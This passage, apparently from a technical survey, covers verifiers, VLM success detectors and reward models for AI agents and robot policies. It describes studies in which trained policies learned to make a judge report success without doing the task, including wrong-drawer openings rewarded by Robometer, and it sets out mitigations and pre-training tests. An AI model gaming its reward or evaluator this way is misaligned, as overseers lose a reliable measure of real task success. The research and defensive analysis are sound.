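More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and its verifier has *s* = *r* = 0.77. It ends with a correct answer at most 46% of the time, however many answers it generates. A stronger model that is right half the time does better with a single unchecked answer.

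*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on programming problems. Each problem's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

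The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a cost *c*. Submitting an accepted program is then worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds

c / (1 + c),

which is 50% for *c* = 1 and 80% for *c* = 4. Easy problems usually yield an accepted program within a few attempts. The problems left after that are mostly hard ones, on which more of the accepted programs are wrong, so further attempts eventually do more harm than good. For a weak model and a high cost, the best number of attempts was zero.

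False alarms matter less here because the model can usually produce another correct answer. The limit disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as when VAL checks plans for a puzzle whose rules are complete. Stroebl and colleagues classify the travel-planning critics as imperfect verifiers.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) extended the analysis to verifiers with correlated errors and tested it on data from 26 models. On the same programming problems, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, but they also make fewer of them, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier study. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct programs passed, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs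 would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A verifier's error rates therefore need to be measured again when the planner changes.

How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In Iyengar's data on repairs to real software, an agent fixed 32.5% of the problems with a single attempt. When a language model rejected patches it rated below 0.5, this fell to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the agent could not try again. The best policy was no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more.

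### Training a policy on a detector's verdicts

A missed failure spoils one task when the detector is used only to decide whether to retry. In reinforcement learning, the detector's output is the reward, so a missed failure reinforces the failed behavior. Over thousands of attempts, the policy can learn to make the detector report success without doing the task.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained VLMs to score a finished attempt from 1 to 5. In simulation, policies learned better from more accurate scores, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then trained a real arm on two tasks, using rewards from three different sources. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

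| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With only 20 trials, the difference between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is probably real. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked for a description of the video, Gemini wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel, but only 2 out of 5 when the drawer had opened.

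These errors slowed learning, but other policies have learned to exploit such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with Qwen3-VL as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern with much larger models. Policies that started from random movements and were rewarded by GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro soon learned to score highly without succeeding.

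Both teams reduced the problem by changing the judge. Gumbsch and colleagues kept the model and rewrote its instruction. A second VLM proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that made fewer errors on three demonstrations, weighting missed failures a hundred times as heavily as false alarms. For moving a can, the share of missed failures fell from 26.1% to zero, while the share of recognised successes fell from 100% to 68.8%. A policy can still learn when the judge misses some successes, as long as it rewards only real ones. For a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, training with the rewritten instruction worked about as well as training with the true outcome.

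The zero is limited evidence because it comes from the same demonstrations that the software used to choose the wording. All the failures were also successful recordings cut off before the end, so the test covered unfinished tasks but not tasks done incorrectly, such as putting a can in the wrong bin.

Schroeder and colleagues trained a new judge that describes what has changed since the last frame before it estimates progress. Its training data include random errors in simulation and real recordings played partly backwards, so that it learns to recognise lost progress. Robots that learned from this judge alone succeeded at 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than ten for the other judges.

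### When success and failure rise together

A rising success rate does not rule out exploitation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from images whether a robot has succeeded. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 11. Training on the simulator's own record of the outcome raised success by 14 points and wrong drawers by only 2. The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each type of reward:

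| Reward during training | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The explanation is that training compares an attempt with the policy's other attempts, not just with successes. Suppose training raises the expected reward *R* but penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to exp(λR), where λ is the strength of the training. For weak training, the share of attempts with outcome *c* changes as

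d log P(c) / dλ = E[R | c] − E[R].

Training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were far above the overall average, so both became more common, replacing attempts in which the robot had achieved little.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.85, because most failures were obvious. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, close to chance.

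Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a test that a team can run before training. Someone labels the outcomes of a few hundred attempts by the original policy, and the team compares the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. In a block-stacking task, the test predicted a problem in one of three arrangements. After training, the robot stacked the wrong block 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and never did so in the other two. The predictions held in all nine comparisons, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions in advance. Each test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

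The correction in the last row of the table requires a simulator, so a robot training in a real kitchen cannot use it. After each attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score those instead. An open upper drawer then no longer earns a reward.

### A better policy can leave harder failures

A detector can also come to miss a larger share of failures when the policy has never trained on its verdicts. In the tray experiment, Guan, Zhang and colleagues selected attempts for training by their true outcome and used the VLM only to monitor them. Success rose from 67% to 97%. In 10,000 attempts each, the untrained policy left the cube hanging in the gripper 1,592 times and the policies in training 175 times. The VLM accepted 31% of these failures (497) from the untrained policy and 49% (86) from the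 policies in training.

The robot made far fewer undetected errors, but the VLM missed a larger share of the remaining errors because more of them were below the rim. Part of this shift came from how the software updated the policy. Updating it without selecting for success raised the share to 41%.

An earlier test of the same VLM and camera found no missed failures, but all the hanging cubes in that test were above the rim. A detector's *r* is therefore an average over a particular mix of failures, and a team that improves its policy needs to measure it again on the remaining failures. If the policy was trained on the detector's verdicts, the new measurement needs labels from another source, such as a person or the simulator's state.

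### Which checks to combine

A robot can combine two checks by accepting a step only if both accept it. With two of the even detectors from the retry example, and independent errors, the share of failures missed falls from 23% to 5%, and the share of successes recognised falls from 77% to 59%. The robot then finishes ten steps 69% of the time, up from 30% with one detector, and needs an average of 2.3 attempts per step. The completion rate is only 43% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and stays at 30% if they are identical.

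Detectors given the same images make many of the same errors. In FailBench, 11 of the 13 detectors misjudged the same 59 attempts. This count excludes the other two, which labeled almost everything a failure. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one such attempt would be expected.

Two detectors that rarely make the same mistakes don't necessarily make a good pair. Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both detectors got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The result was only 0.04 for RoboFAC-7B and the smallest Qwen3-VL model, because one rejected almost every attempt and the other accepted almost every attempt, so neither's verdicts help identify which attempts worked.

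Asking more judges of the same kind can help or hurt. Suppose one judge accepts a share T₁ of right answers and F₁ of wrong ones, and a majority of *k* judges accepts T_k and F_k. With unlimited attempts, the majority makes the final answer less reliable if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

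Checks that use different evidence are a better basis for combination, though they can still fail together:

| Combination | What the second check adds | When both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plan verifier and success detector | Slips and other failures during execution | The rules and the instruction both omit a requirement |
| Affordance score and success detector | The result of this particular attempt | Both learned from the same wrong labels |
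| Two cameras | A view of what one camera cannot see | The outcome depends on contact that neither shows |
| Check for erratic movement and VLM | Robots that are stuck or smoothly doing the wrong thing | The robot moves normally and the final error is hard to see |
| Screenshot judge and state check | Values that are not on the screen | Both apply the same wrong reading of the request |

A verifier can also depend on the detector it is supposed to complement. If a VLM supplies the verifier's starting state and wrongly lists the mug as on the shelf, the verifier will approve a plan that leaves it on the living-room table. The same VLM, acting as the success detector, may then report that the task is done.

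Each extra check adds its own false alarms. If four checks each independently reject 5% of good steps, together they reject 19%, and a ten-step task has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A cheap rule check before the VLM call can save money by stopping impossible actions early, but it doesn't reduce the VLM's false alarms on the remaining steps.

To find out whether a second check is worth adding, a team can run it on the failures that the first check accepted. Suppose the second check recognises 77% of all failures but only 20% of the ones the first check accepted. Together, the two checks would still miss 18% of failures, rather than the 5% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates.
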